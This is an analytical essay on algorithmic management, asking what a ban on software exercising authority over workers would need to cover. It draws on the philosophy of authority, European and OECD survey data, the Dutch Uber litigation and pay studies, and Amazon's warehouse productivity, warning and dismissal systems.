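# What It Would Mean to Forbid AI Systems from Exercising Authority over People

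## When software has authority over a person

Employers and online platforms use software to assign tasks, draw up rosters, track how fast people work, score them, issue warnings and sometimes end their access to work. This practice, usually called algorithmic management, began with gig-work apps, which match people to short jobs, and has since spread to shops, warehouses, hospitals and banks. Legislators in Europe and California have responded with rules that reserve some of these decisions for human beings. Those rules raise the more general question of whether a society could forbid AI systems from exercising any authority over people, and what the prohibition would have to cover. The answer depends largely on what counts as authority, because the same program can inform a worker or command her with no change to its code.

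A hypothetical parcel depot runs a program that gives each packer a weekly score out of 100, calculated from parcels packed and parcels returned damaged. One packer scores 58. Without changing the formula, the depot could use the score in three ways. In the mildest, only the packer sees her score, and she can act on it or ignore it. In the second, the depot also sends it to her shift manager, who may raise it with her, or may know that she spent the week training a new colleague and leave it alone. In the third, the depot connects the program to its personnel system, so that any packer who stays below 60 for three weeks receives an email ending their contract.

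Authority here means a recognised standing to decide what others must do. Those who recognise it expect people to comply with instructions, not just consider them.

### Authority, power and advice

Power is broader than authority. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) explains power over a person as the ability to get him to do what he otherwise would not. It can work by changing how well his life goes, what options he has, or what he believes and wants. A mugger has this kind of power but no authority. Influence is power that works only through beliefs and desires. A video site's recommendations, for example, influence what people want to watch next, but nobody thinks viewers are obliged to follow them. Advice, which is weaker still, is output that a person can ignore without penalty and without having to justify ignoring it.

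A patient who trusts a diagnosis treats the doctor as an authority on what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls this theoretical authority and contrasts it with practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. A chatbot that suggests a cause for a rash can have at most theoretical authority, while a program that puts a nurse on the six o'clock shift involves the practical kind. Political philosophers also speak of de facto authority, which a state has when people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right to rule, whether or not it does. This descriptive sense is the useful one for a ban, because a legislator needs to know whether workers treat an output as binding and can leave open whether they should.

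The best-known account of how an authoritative instruction affects the person who receives it comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. Ordinarily, a person deciding what to do weighs her reasons. A packer choosing her next order might consider which shelf is nearest, which van leaves first and how sore her back is. A colleague's tip gives her one more reason to weigh, but an instruction from her supervisor takes the place of those reasons. In a passage quoted in Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Raz writes that an authority's decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others" but is meant to replace them.

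On this view, an authoritative instruction gives a person two reasons. The first is a reason to do what the instruction says, which holds because of who gave it, regardless of what the action is. The second is a reason not to act on their own reasons for or against the action, which makes it a second-order reason. An instruction can replace only some of the person's own reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a manager's directive displaces the employee's thought that some other task would be more efficient, but it may not displace the thought that the task is dangerous or immoral.

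A threat adds to a person's reasons without replacing them. A packer who obeys only to avoid a fine for packing in the wrong order is still weighing her own reasons, even if the fine is a very strong one. Workplaces often combine threats with the kind of authority Raz describes, and a court cannot inspect a packer's deliberations to separate the two. It can inspect her payslip, so a legal test has to use what she would lose by refusing as a proxy for authority in Raz's sense.

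*Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, by the philosopher Stephen Darwall, gives some reason to think the stand-in is fair. Raz holds that the normal way to justify authority is to show that people act better on their own reasons by following it than by judging for themselves. Darwall replies that this is the wrong kind of reason, because people under genuine authority are answerable for complying, and someone else's superior judgement does not by itself make them answerable. A route planner may know the roads better than any driver, but a driver does not owe it an explanation for taking another turn. Once an employer logs the turn and asks about it, the route is no longer advice, because the driver does owe an explanation.

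### Whose authority it is

One objection is that none of this gives software any authority. When an employer pins a roster to a wall, the authority belongs to the employer. Likewise, the packer's contract is with the depot, and if the email that ends it is unlawful, she sues the depot. On this view, a ban on AI authority forbids something that does not exist, and the law should regulate employers instead.

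Much of this seems right. Lazar grants that a system which applies rules somebody wrote in advance may be only a tool, in which case the people under it are subject to whoever installed it. His test is effective control. If a system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it runs too fast and at too large a scale for its owners to control effectively, he thinks the system itself perhaps exercises power. Roughly, it must be able to affect someone substantially, it must have been able to do otherwise, and no other agent can be in effective control of it. It need not be conscious or morally responsible. Even so, power is less than authority, and many readers will object to describing a program as "able to do otherwise".

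A more modest reply, which avoids that dispute, is that the employer can hold all the authority and still exercise it through a system that nobody checks case by case. The depot's directors chose a threshold of 60, but nobody decided that this packer should lose her job, and nobody who could have stopped the email knew she was training a colleague. A court's authority also comes from the state, yet it would matter a great deal if the court issued sentences without a judge having read the file.

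In *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2023), a post for the Institute for the Future of Work, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl describes a dispute at a large online retailer. Workers claimed that the company had sacked them for trying to form a union. The company replied that its local managers neither understood nor controlled the system that had fired the workers. A company in such a dispute has every motive to say that no human made the choice, but the defence is troubling whether or not it was true. Either nobody on the site was exercising the power to dismiss, or somebody was and the system helped conceal it. Bought-in software makes it harder to trace who is responsible because, as Adams-Prassl points out in *Regulating AI at Work*, responsibility then spreads along the chain of suppliers.

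A ban can forbid an employer, platform or agency from exercising its authority over someone when no person has made the decision about her. The organisation can remain legally answerable for the result, and lawmakers need not settle whether the program itself "holds" any authority.

### Four questions that separate advice from command

Sometimes the software's design determines whether a person can refuse. Lazar uses the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's term "technological management" for making unwanted behaviour impossible instead of punishing it. For example, if a scanner accepts only the next parcel on its list, the packer can refuse only by putting the scanner down.

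A worker can usually refuse a system's instruction, but the consequences of refusing matter. There may be none, or she may get a lower score that affects next week's shifts, or she may lose her job. Small penalties can add up, and a worker who does not know whether the system counts her refusals may well behave as if it does. It helps to assess these consequences the way Lazar measures power, by how substantial the effects are and how much of a person's life they reach.

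The next question is who can change the outcome. The shift manager at the depot might agree that the email is unfair but have no access to the personnel system, and so be unable to withdraw it. Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and power to change the result.

The last question is whether anyone reviews the output before it takes effect. An appeal may restore the packer's job a month later, but she has gone a month without wages. Even a review beforehand can be a formality. A manager who approves forty dismissals in ten minutes is rubber-stamping, which means approving the system's output without examining it.

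| Use of the score | Can the packer refuse? | What does refusal cost? | Who can change the outcome? | Does anyone look first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On her own screen | Yes | Nothing | She can | No consequence follows |
| On her manager's screen | She can argue | Depends on the manager | The manager | Yes, if the manager examines it |
| Automatic email | No | Her job | Nobody on site | No |

The score on the manager's screen is hard to classify because the same output can be advice to one person and carry more force for another. If the manager can ignore a low score without explanation, the score is advice to her. If the depot requires written reasons when she spares a low scorer but not when she follows the score, the score puts pressure on her and leaves the packer worse off, even though a human still signs everything. Many real systems probably fall into this second group. According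 to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), most current applications assist or augment managers and do not fully automate their decisions, but they often make work more intense despite the oversight.

### Directing, scheduling, disciplining, dismissing

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do or support what managers do: assign, schedule, monitor, evaluate, pay, discipline and dismiss. Under Adams-Prassl's definition, an employer collects or creates information to organise or evaluate work, and/or uses that information to support or fully automate decisions about working conditions. The definition rightly doesn't mention machine learning, since a spreadsheet could apply the depot's rule about three weeks below 60. Lazar thinks it matters little whether a system deserves the name "AI", because most of the same moral problems come with any automation. A ban that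 applied only to AI in a narrow technical sense would let the depot keep using its rule.

Four of these functions come closest to giving software command over people. Directing means telling people what to do, in what order or how fast, with some adverse consequence if they don't comply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a bill on workplace software, describes Amadeus HoTSOS, a hotel system that sends housekeepers and maintenance staff instructions in real time. It reorders and reassigns their tasks as guests check in or make requests. Scheduling sets when people work and, for anyone on variable hours, how much they earn.

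Disciplining covers warnings, lost bonuses and other penalties short of dismissal. The committee also describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to rate how safely drivers drove. The system lowered drivers' ratings when other cars cut them off, and some drivers wrongly lost their eligibility for a bonus. Dismissing ends the working relationship. On a platform, it usually means deactivation, where the company closes or suspends a worker's account, which stops their work.

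These four exclude monitoring because watching someone is not the same as telling her what to do, though it supplies the data for everything else. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's science service, also separates digital monitoring from algorithmic management, which it divides into algorithmic direction (hours, tasks, instructions, pace) and algorithmic evaluation (automatic rankings, rewards and penalties).

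### How common it is

The most striking figures come from employers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them and published the results in February 2025. It asked about 15 uses of software, grouped under instruction, monitoring and evaluation. The table gives the share of managers whose firms provide such tools, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

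| Region | At least one tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

American firms also use more of these tools at once. In the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of US managers report that their firms use ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often use three to five and Japanese firms most often use just one. The contrast is sharpest for intrusive uses: 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD.

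The 90% figure counts any firm with at least one tool, even one that only records working time, so it is not the share of Americans managed by software. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition. Consequential uses are much less common. Across all six countries, 14% of managers report tools that sanction poor performance and 23% report tools that reward good performance. Managers whose firms use such software still have concerns, the most common of which, reported by 28%, is that nobody is clearly accountable for a wrong decision.

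Surveys of workers produce smaller numbers, and one comes close to measuring authority in the sense used here. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) draws on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries. The interviewers asked whether automatic systems sometimes did things that managers typically do, "with little or no human input". Such systems allocated hours to 24% of workers and tasks to 21%, while 10% had to follow automated instructions and 5% had their pace set by a device. National differences were large, with 40% of Polish workers receiving their tasks automatically, compared with 7% in Greece.

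Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, published the newest figures in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which uses a 2024 survey. Among employees, 19% said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that it allocated their tasks and 10% that it determined their hours. The figure for tasks is close to the other survey's, but the figure for hours is far below the other survey's 24%. Wording may explain some of the gap. A worker whose roster arrives on an app could say that a device allocates her hours automatically, even if a manager drew up the roster, but might hesitate to say that a program determines them.

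The totals rise again under broader definitions. EPRS cites the same 2024 survey as Eurofound to report that 42.3% of EU workers are "affected" by algorithmic management, and a Eurobarometer poll that puts the figure at 51.3%. Eurofound's three shares would cover at most 47% of employees, even with no overlap, so EPRS was probably counting more kinds of software. Euronews (2025) reports a study for the European Commission that counted workplaces instead of workers and found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made.

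Dismissal barely appears in this evidence. It is not among the OECD's 15 uses or the eight practices in the survey of 70,316 people. The closest item in that survey was whether a system could cancel or suspend workers' shifts if their rating fell below a minimum, and 7% said this applied to them. Evidence on dismissal, the most serious use of the software, therefore has to come more from individual cases and court records than from surveys.

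Platform workers are controlled more closely than most employees. In a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, three-quarters of people who work remotely through online platforms reported constant time tracking, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). Among EU workers generally, 37% have their hours digitally monitored. Some conventional jobs are becoming more like platform work. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found the heaviest algorithmic management among workers whose only digital tool is a mobile device, who reported an average of 1.62 of the eight practices, compared with 0.95 across the whole sample. They see a resemblance to on-location platform work, where workers get jobs through a phone that also collects the data the software uses to manage them.

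## Ride-hailing: how an app directs drivers who are free to refuse

The Amsterdam District Court (2021) held that drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber came under its authority once they logged in to the app. Uber's Dutch terms of July 2020 let drivers choose when, where and for how long to use the app, whether to accept a ride, and whether to drive for competitors at the same time. The packer at the parcel depot has none of these freedoms. To decide the case, the judges had to establish what the app did to drivers who refused what it offered. Their findings let us follow a shift and see the consequences of each refusal, although Uber has changed some of the details since.

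### A shift, one refusal at a time

Before her first ride, a driver had to accept terms that Uber alone wrote and regularly changed. Drivers who disliked a change could either accept it or stop using the app.

Once a driver has logged in, a program that Uber calls batched matching decides which rides she sees. It takes all the drivers and passengers in a group at a given moment, compares pick-up points, destinations and the direction each driver is heading, and sends out offers. The first driver to accept an offer gets the ride. She has nothing to refuse at this stage, because she never sees rides offered only to other drivers. Matching gives Uber power over her in Lazar's sense because it determines her options, even though it doesn't tell her to do anything.

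The driver then has a few seconds to respond to an offer. In 2021 the offer showed the pick-up point, the expected driving time and the passenger's average rating, with a note if the trip would last more than half an hour. If she declined one ride, she lost only that fare. If she ignored three in a row, the app logged her out, though she could log in again. Uber's reason was that passengers wait longer when drivers stay logged in without wanting work. That seems fair, and a log-out that the driver can reverse is a weak form of direction.

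Withholding information from drivers is harder to defend. Uber told the court that it limited what drivers saw so that they could not accept only the rides that paid them best. A driver with a few seconds and incomplete information is free to refuse a ride, but she has little basis for deciding which ones to refuse. Uber now says that drivers see their earnings and the destination before they decide, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

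Drivers also worry about penalties they can't see. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study of British drivers, a workshop participant described how a driver who gets no new jobs wonders whether rejecting the last two was the cause and concludes, "Oh I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". Even if no such penalty exists, the suspicion gets Uber some of the compliance that an order would.

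Uber sets the fare, and the driver can accept or refuse it. She and the passenger could change the fare by agreeing on a different route, but the court doubted that many passengers would agree to pay more. One clause made the driver solely responsible for choosing the route, but another required her to take the most efficient one. Uber decided fare disputes and could deduct a passenger's refund from the driver's pay. A driver who ignores the suggested route therefore loses no pay unless somebody complains.

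A driver was less free to refuse a ride once she had accepted it. Uber could block a driver who cancelled more than 20% of the rides she had accepted, and could exclude one whose average rating fell below 4.5 out of 5. Both rules were a way of directing drivers, because a driver who fell short could lose her work. The rating rule didn't specify what she should do, so she had to guess what would make passengers rate her highly enough to stay above Uber's cut-off.

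Surge prompts look more like advice. Surge pricing raises fares where passengers outnumber available drivers, and a driver who ignores the prompt keeps everything she already had. FNV, the Dutch trade union federation that brought the 2021 case, argued that Uber uses its rates this way to match the supply of taxis to local demand. Drivers who follow the prompts may not earn more, either. Binns and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Brodeur and Nield, who used changes in the weather to show that dynamic pricing can reduce drivers' income.

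Bonuses are the hardest to classify. Uber gave drivers Gold, Platinum or Diamond status if they collected enough points, kept their rating at 4.85 or more and cancelled no more than 4% of accepted rides. Driving at certain times earned extra points. At Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, a Diamond driver went straight to the front of the digital queue. This delayed everyone behind her, so drivers who ignored the scheme ended up waiting longer, at least at the airport. Only 4.7% of drivers had Platinum status and 2.1% had Diamond, which limits how much this incentive can explain.

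### What happened to pay when the price began to move

In 2015 Lee and colleagues studied how drivers used online forums to make sense of the software that allocated their work. A year later, Rosenblat and Stark argued that Uber controls drivers through "information and power asymmetries", meaning roughly that the company knows far more than drivers do and can use that knowledge. Uber has since rebuilt its pricing, so both studies are now dated.

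Uber drivers in Britain used to receive a fare based on the time and distance of the trip, minus a fixed commission of 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had apparently reached the rest of the UK. The passenger's fare and the driver's fee now vary independently, depending on the place, the time, the likelihood that somebody will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber's share therefore varies from trip to trip, and Uber forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid.

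Binns and colleagues got around this with data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, 258 drivers contributed their records, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers attended a session to help decide what the researchers should measure. The hourly pay figure depended heavily on what counted as working time. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pick-up or carrying a passenger. A British employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available. Between 2020 and 2024 drivers averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition and £15.98 on the tribunal's, both before fuel, insurance and maintenance.

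| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, all available time (inflation-adjusted) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, Uber's definition (inflation-adjusted) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay rows compare the year before the change with the year after. The surplus row compares January 2020–February 2022 with March 2023–October 2024, because Uber's records had no usable fares for the year in between. Surplus is what the passenger paid minus what the driver received, before deducting Uber's staff and other overheads.

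Uber responded to reports of very high commissions by saying that they disappear when averaged over a week and that its share had been stable for years. Its average share did stay at 25% in the Oxford data, but the spread around that average changed. Uber took more than half of some fares, while on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It took its largest shares on the most expensive trips, on which drivers earned less per minute.

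Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average fell by £1.45, from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than in the whole sample, but the whole-sample figures in the table show a fall of £3.14, so the two comparisons probably treat inflation differently.

The researchers tested how well one year's trips predicted pay in the next, using a statistical model trained on more than 60 features of each trip, such as distance and time of day. They scored it with R-squared, on which 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative number is worse than that. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored about minus 54 on 2023. The new pattern was learnable by 2024, when a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89. Drivers learn from experience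 how much an evening near the station pays, and that knowledge must have become much less useful. A driver who can no longer predict her earnings has more reason to go where the app directs her.

The evidence that pay fell is stronger than the evidence that dynamic pricing caused the fall. The sample is small next to about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and it includes only people motivated enough to hand over their records. There was also no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Drivers blamed a recruitment drive that put more cars on the road, and in most months since 2023 they spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. But the pay system is part of that explanation too, because Uber does not pay for waiting and so loses little by having too many drivers logged in.

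Figures from the United States are less detailed. *FairFare* (2025), which pooled drivers' records for a labour organisation there, found that customers paid an average of $24.71, of which drivers received $13.60 plus $2.82 in tips. Uber keeps less than the difference, because fees account for some of it.

### The collective claim over pay

In September 2026 the argument over pay reached the Amsterdam District Court, where a non-profit foundation, Stichting WIE International, is suing Uber's Dutch company and its American parent. The case is led by Worker Info Exchange, whose founder, James Farrar, won the UK Supreme Court case on working time. The claim relates to about 241,000 drivers. According to WIE International's extract from the writ, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, it covers anyone who has driven at least one Uber ride since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands,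 Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK.

The main allegation rests on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law. With some exceptions, that article forbids automated decisions that significantly affect people and are made without meaningful human involvement. The foundation argues that Uber makes two such decisions on every ride, when it chooses which driver gets the offer and sets the driver's fee. It also alleges that Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' data without a legal basis and, for more than two years up to November 2023, sent that data to the United States without proper safeguards. It wants Uber to stop the automated decisions, destroy the data behind them and pay compensation.

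The economics consultancy Oxera estimated the losses for the foundation. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports Oxera's main figures as £5,300 a year for affected drivers in the UK and €7,500 in the Netherlands. According to the writ, 66.7% of the British drivers in the data lost income but only 48% of the Dutch ones did, so the Dutch average covers a minority of the drivers sampled. Oxera's estimate of £3.44 an hour for affected British drivers is close to the Oxford figure, but the match is weaker support than it looks, since both rest on records that drivers obtained with help from the organisations now behind the case.

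Uber rejects the allegations. It says that fares depend on real-time information about the trip, such as length and destination, and that it does not adjust the price to an individual driver's behaviour or record of accepting rides. It also says that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips. Drivers say that the app has offered the same job to different people at different rates, and they fear that it is learning the least each of them will accept. One Rotterdam driver told reporters, "The boss is the algorithm." The Irish Examiner quotes Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, as saying in 2023 that the company could do better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based partly on their behaviour. His remark makes the allegation about how trips are allocated more plausible, but it does not contradict Uber's denial about price.

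The Oxford data don't fit well with the drivers' theory that Uber paid least to those who would accept anything. That theory predicts that drivers with high acceptance rates would have done worst, but those whose pay held up after the change tended to accept slightly more of their offers. This could mean that Uber rewards acceptance or that drivers accept more when the offers are better, and the data don't show which.

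When the foundation announced the case, Uber had not yet seen the claim, and no court had tested it. One difficulty will be that Article 22 applies to "a decision", and a single fare that is £2 too low hardly affects anyone significantly, though thousands of them may. Another difficulty is the denial, since a price that depended only on the trip would be harder to describe as a decision about a particular driver.

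Drivers have had some success using the same law. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had wrongly rejected British drivers' requests for information about matching, upfront prices and ratings (summarised in WageIndicator's *April 2023*). The court said the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand a decision or challenge it.

### What became of "modern authority"

In the 2021 case, the court had to decide an older question, whether drivers were employees. Dutch law requires an employment contract to involve work, wages and authority. The district court readily found the first two, so the outcome depended on the third. No manager told drivers what to do, but the judges thought that technology had made authority more indirect and often digital, and they found a "modern relationship of authority" in the way the app worked. Uber chose who received which offer and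 at what fare, drivers could lose access because of their ratings, and the app logged them out if they repeatedly refused rides. Uber had also said at the hearing that it could adjust the app to change what drivers needed for each status and which rides they got.

The court accepted that drivers could refuse rides, choose their hours and use rival apps. It held that none of this mattered once they had logged in, because from then on the algorithm had "a disciplining and instructing effect". It ruled that everyone who drove in person under their own agreement with Uber was an employee and was owed the wages in the taxi industry's collective agreement, even though it knew that some drivers did not want this.

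The reasoning is stronger for the rating and cancellation cut-offs, which enforce instructions with the threat of lost work, than for the status tiers, which reached few drivers and are closer to an ordinary bonus. If a court treated every financial incentive as authority, almost any paid arrangement would qualify.

In 2022 judges suspended the ruling while Uber appealed. In March 2023 the Dutch Supreme Court decided a separate case about the delivery company Deliveroo, and told courts to weigh all the circumstances of a working relationship, including whether the worker behaves like an entrepreneur. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which was hearing Uber's appeal, asked how much entrepreneurial behavior should count. According to a summary by VATupdate, the court's interim view was that Uber largely determines how drivers do their work and sets what they earn.

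The Supreme Court's adviser, Advocate General Ruth de Bock, recommended giving only limited weight to entrepreneurship outside the job, according to HeadFirst's *Ruling in FNV Uber case important for freelancers and clients*. The court disagreed in February 2025, holding that no factor ranks above the others and that entrepreneurship counts in full.

On 27 January 2026 the Court of Appeal applied that answer and overturned the 2021 ruling. It found that the six drivers who had joined Uber's side were self-employed, citing their investment in their cars, their choice of hours, their freedom to turn down rides and the risks they bore, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026). Other drivers might still be employees, but the union had asked for a ruling on all of them, and the court had too little information about individuals or subgroups to decide which ones were, as act legal's *Uber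 drivers are not automatically employees* explains. Uber called the result a great victory for drivers. FNV said it was considering an appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Dutch News' *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026).

None of these accounts reports the Court of Appeal finding that the app exercises no control. But the idea of modern authority can no longer settle the case on its own, because control is now one factor among several and a driver's own investments can outweigh it. A platform specialist writing in WageIndicator's *Legal rights and the labour market in the Dutch context*, who had not read the whole judgment, was surprised at how little attention it seemed to pay to the technology. The specialist also points out that buying a car may show dependence as easily as independence. A driver with a loan to repay is less able to refuse rides,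 whatever her tax status.

### Direction without an order

In the 2021 Dutch ruling, the right to refuse a ride did not negate the app's control over drivers, but in the 2026 ruling it counted as evidence that they were running a business. Both views have some merit, because how much a right to refuse helps drivers depends on their circumstances. A driver who has savings and uses three apps can turn down a poor offer. But FNV claimed that many drivers spend 80 to 90% of their time on Uber. If those drivers refuse a poor offer, they often have to wait without pay for another that may be no better.

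Incentives can direct people without anyone giving an order. Suppose Uber needs fifty more cars at a stadium at eleven at night. A traditional taxi firm would have a dispatcher send them. Uber can instead raise fares near the stadium, offer extra points for that hour and send fewer rides to drivers elsewhere, and it doesn't matter which fifty drivers come. Any one driver can stay at home, but the group still does roughly what the company wanted. Raz's account of authority captures almost none of this, because each driver is still weighing her own reasons, even though Uber has changed what those reasons are.

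A ban on instructions alone would therefore leave most of the app untouched, while a ban on every incentive would forbid extra pay for night work whenever a computer calculated it. A more sensible ban would probably apply when a driver who refuses a job loses something beyond that job, such as access to the app, her place in a queue or her chance of later offers. Uber could then keep surge prices, but a person would have to decide whether to shut out a driver with a low rating or too many cancellations, and Uber would have to show that declining rides carries no hidden penalty.

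A ban that protected only employees would leave out the six drivers who won in 2026, even though they use the same software as other drivers. The EU's new presumption that platform workers are employees may bring more drivers under such a ban, but it will still leave some out. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to drivers whether or not they are employees, which helps explain why the challenge to Uber's pay system now rests on privacy law.

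## Warehouses: work rates, shift scheduling and automatic warnings

Most warehouse workers are employees, so unlike Uber's drivers they don't need a court to decide whether they work under a company's authority. It is harder to establish how much of that authority is exercised by software without anyone checking it. Amazon is the best-documented case, because a dismissal dispute in Baltimore, a fine in France and a US Senate investigation each made some of its internal rules public.

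### From a scan to a warning

A warehouse worker scans each item she shelves, picks or packs. The scanner records the item and the time, and software uses those times to measure her work. In Amazon's French warehouses, the software tracks 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. A supervisor there can look up a worker's latest mistake, the time of each scan and how many items she handled in the past hour.

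The fullest account of the American warehouses is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 people, most of whom had come forward themselves, so the testimony probably leans towards workers with a grievance. Amazon supplied only 285 documents, but some of them are more revealing than the interviews.

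Amazon measures speed there by "rate", the number of tasks per hour, and "takt time", the number of seconds between scans. Workers reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for shelving and 450 for picking. For sealing small envelopes the rate was 600, or one every six seconds, which comes to 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over his whole shift, and the clock kept running while he stretched, went to the toilet or waited for someone to fix a machine.

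The system also adds up the time when a worker should be scanning and isn't. Amazon calls this "unknown idle time" if nobody has recorded a valid reason for it. Some legitimate work produces few scans, and Wolters Kluwer gives training new employees as an example. The packer who spent her week training a colleague would look idle in a system like this unless somebody entered an explanation.

Targets come from the workers' past speeds. Amazon's Canadian warehouses set the expected rate at the level that 75% of workers already meet or beat, according to PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*. If the 75th-fastest of a hundred packers manages 200 parcels an hour, 200 becomes the target and 25 people are below it. If those 25 speed up or leave, the target can rise the next time Amazon sets it, without any manager deciding that people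 should work faster.

In the United States, Amazon told the Senate committee in September 2024 that it compares each worker every week with others doing the same job in the same building. It may discipline the slowest 5%, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon says this is very rare. New workers are exempt for their first 160 hours. In 2020, a worker's rate also had to be no more than half of what Amazon expected. The committee could not find out whether this condition still applies. Somebody is always in the bottom 5%, however hard they all work, so without the condition workers could get warnings for slowness even in a warehouse where everyone works near the target.

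Amazon also disciplines people for mistakes, so speeding up can be risky. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a worker in his fifties named Bryson, who got two more write-ups in a month when his speed was improving. He had reached 371 items an hour but was making errors. He then handled nearly 8,000 items in four days, accurately enough for Amazon to tell him he had met or exceeded expectations, but by then his feet were swelling and his body ached.

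Warnings for idle time involve more human judgement. In December 2023 a worker in Washington State had 48 minutes of unknown idle time in one morning and explained that they had needed the toilet several times. A manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued a written warning for the remaining 34. The manager reviewed the case before the warning took effect and had the power to change the result. But the software had already presented the case as a count of unexplained minutes, and the manager decided it by subtracting the excused minutes from that count.

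Other employers can buy similar tools. In June 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described Centrical, which collects live data on how quickly and accurately people complete tasks and turns it into rankings, game-like scores and dashboards for managers. WorkTime uses office workers' computer activity to rank them by productivity and distraction.

### The Baltimore letter

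Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency, Lecher (2019) reported in The Verge article *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*. His main source was a letter from an Amazon lawyer answering a dismissed worker's complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time employees in 2019, according to the extract from Lecher's article in Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*, so Amazon was dismissing more than a tenth of them a year for low productivity alone.

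Lecher quotes the lawyer as writing that Amazon's system tracks each worker's productivity and issues warnings and dismissals for slow or poor work, "without input from supervisors". Read literally, that describes the depot's automatic email.

Amazon denied that it fired people by robot and said that supervisors could override the process. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* says that managers asked workers each day about time away from their workstations and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. After several warnings, the system ended the worker's employment automatically. Amazon also told Business Insider that about 300 employees had "turned over" for reasons related to productivity, and that dismissals had fallen over the previous two years in Baltimore and across North America.

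The letter and the denial are easier to reconcile than they look. A system can generate every dismissal by itself while a supervisor has the power to stop it. Amazon also had different reasons for stressing one half or the other. Before the labour board it helped to say that no supervisor had been involved, because then no supervisor could have singled the worker out. In the press it helped to say that supervisors were in charge. (This may be the dispute at an online retailer that Adams-Prassl describes.)

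None of the accounts of the letter includes the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers reject or change. If Baltimore's supervisors stopped half of the warnings, the system was doing little more than drafting them, but if they stopped one in a hundred, their power to override it made hardly any difference. Reviewers do often approve whatever a system puts in front of them.

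### Supervisors who follow the software too

Even an active supervisor may have little freedom. At several Amazon sites, the junior managers who could speak up for a slow worker have targets of their own. A program called Apollo lists the workers they must "audit" that day, and they are supposed to concentrate on those with the lowest rates. The program requires managers to ask workers in one shelving job to name the expected rate (250 an hour) and takt time (12 seconds), and to watch whether workers in another job take less than a second to read the screen.

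One of these managers told the Senate HELP Committee that the audits were among her "non-negotiables" and that her bosses confronted her if she skipped them. Another was uneasy about pushing someone who might be having a bad day, but she knew her superiors judged her by her team's results. The committee doesn't know how many sites work this way. At those that do, a law requiring a manager's signature on every warning would add a person who is under the same pressure as the workers.

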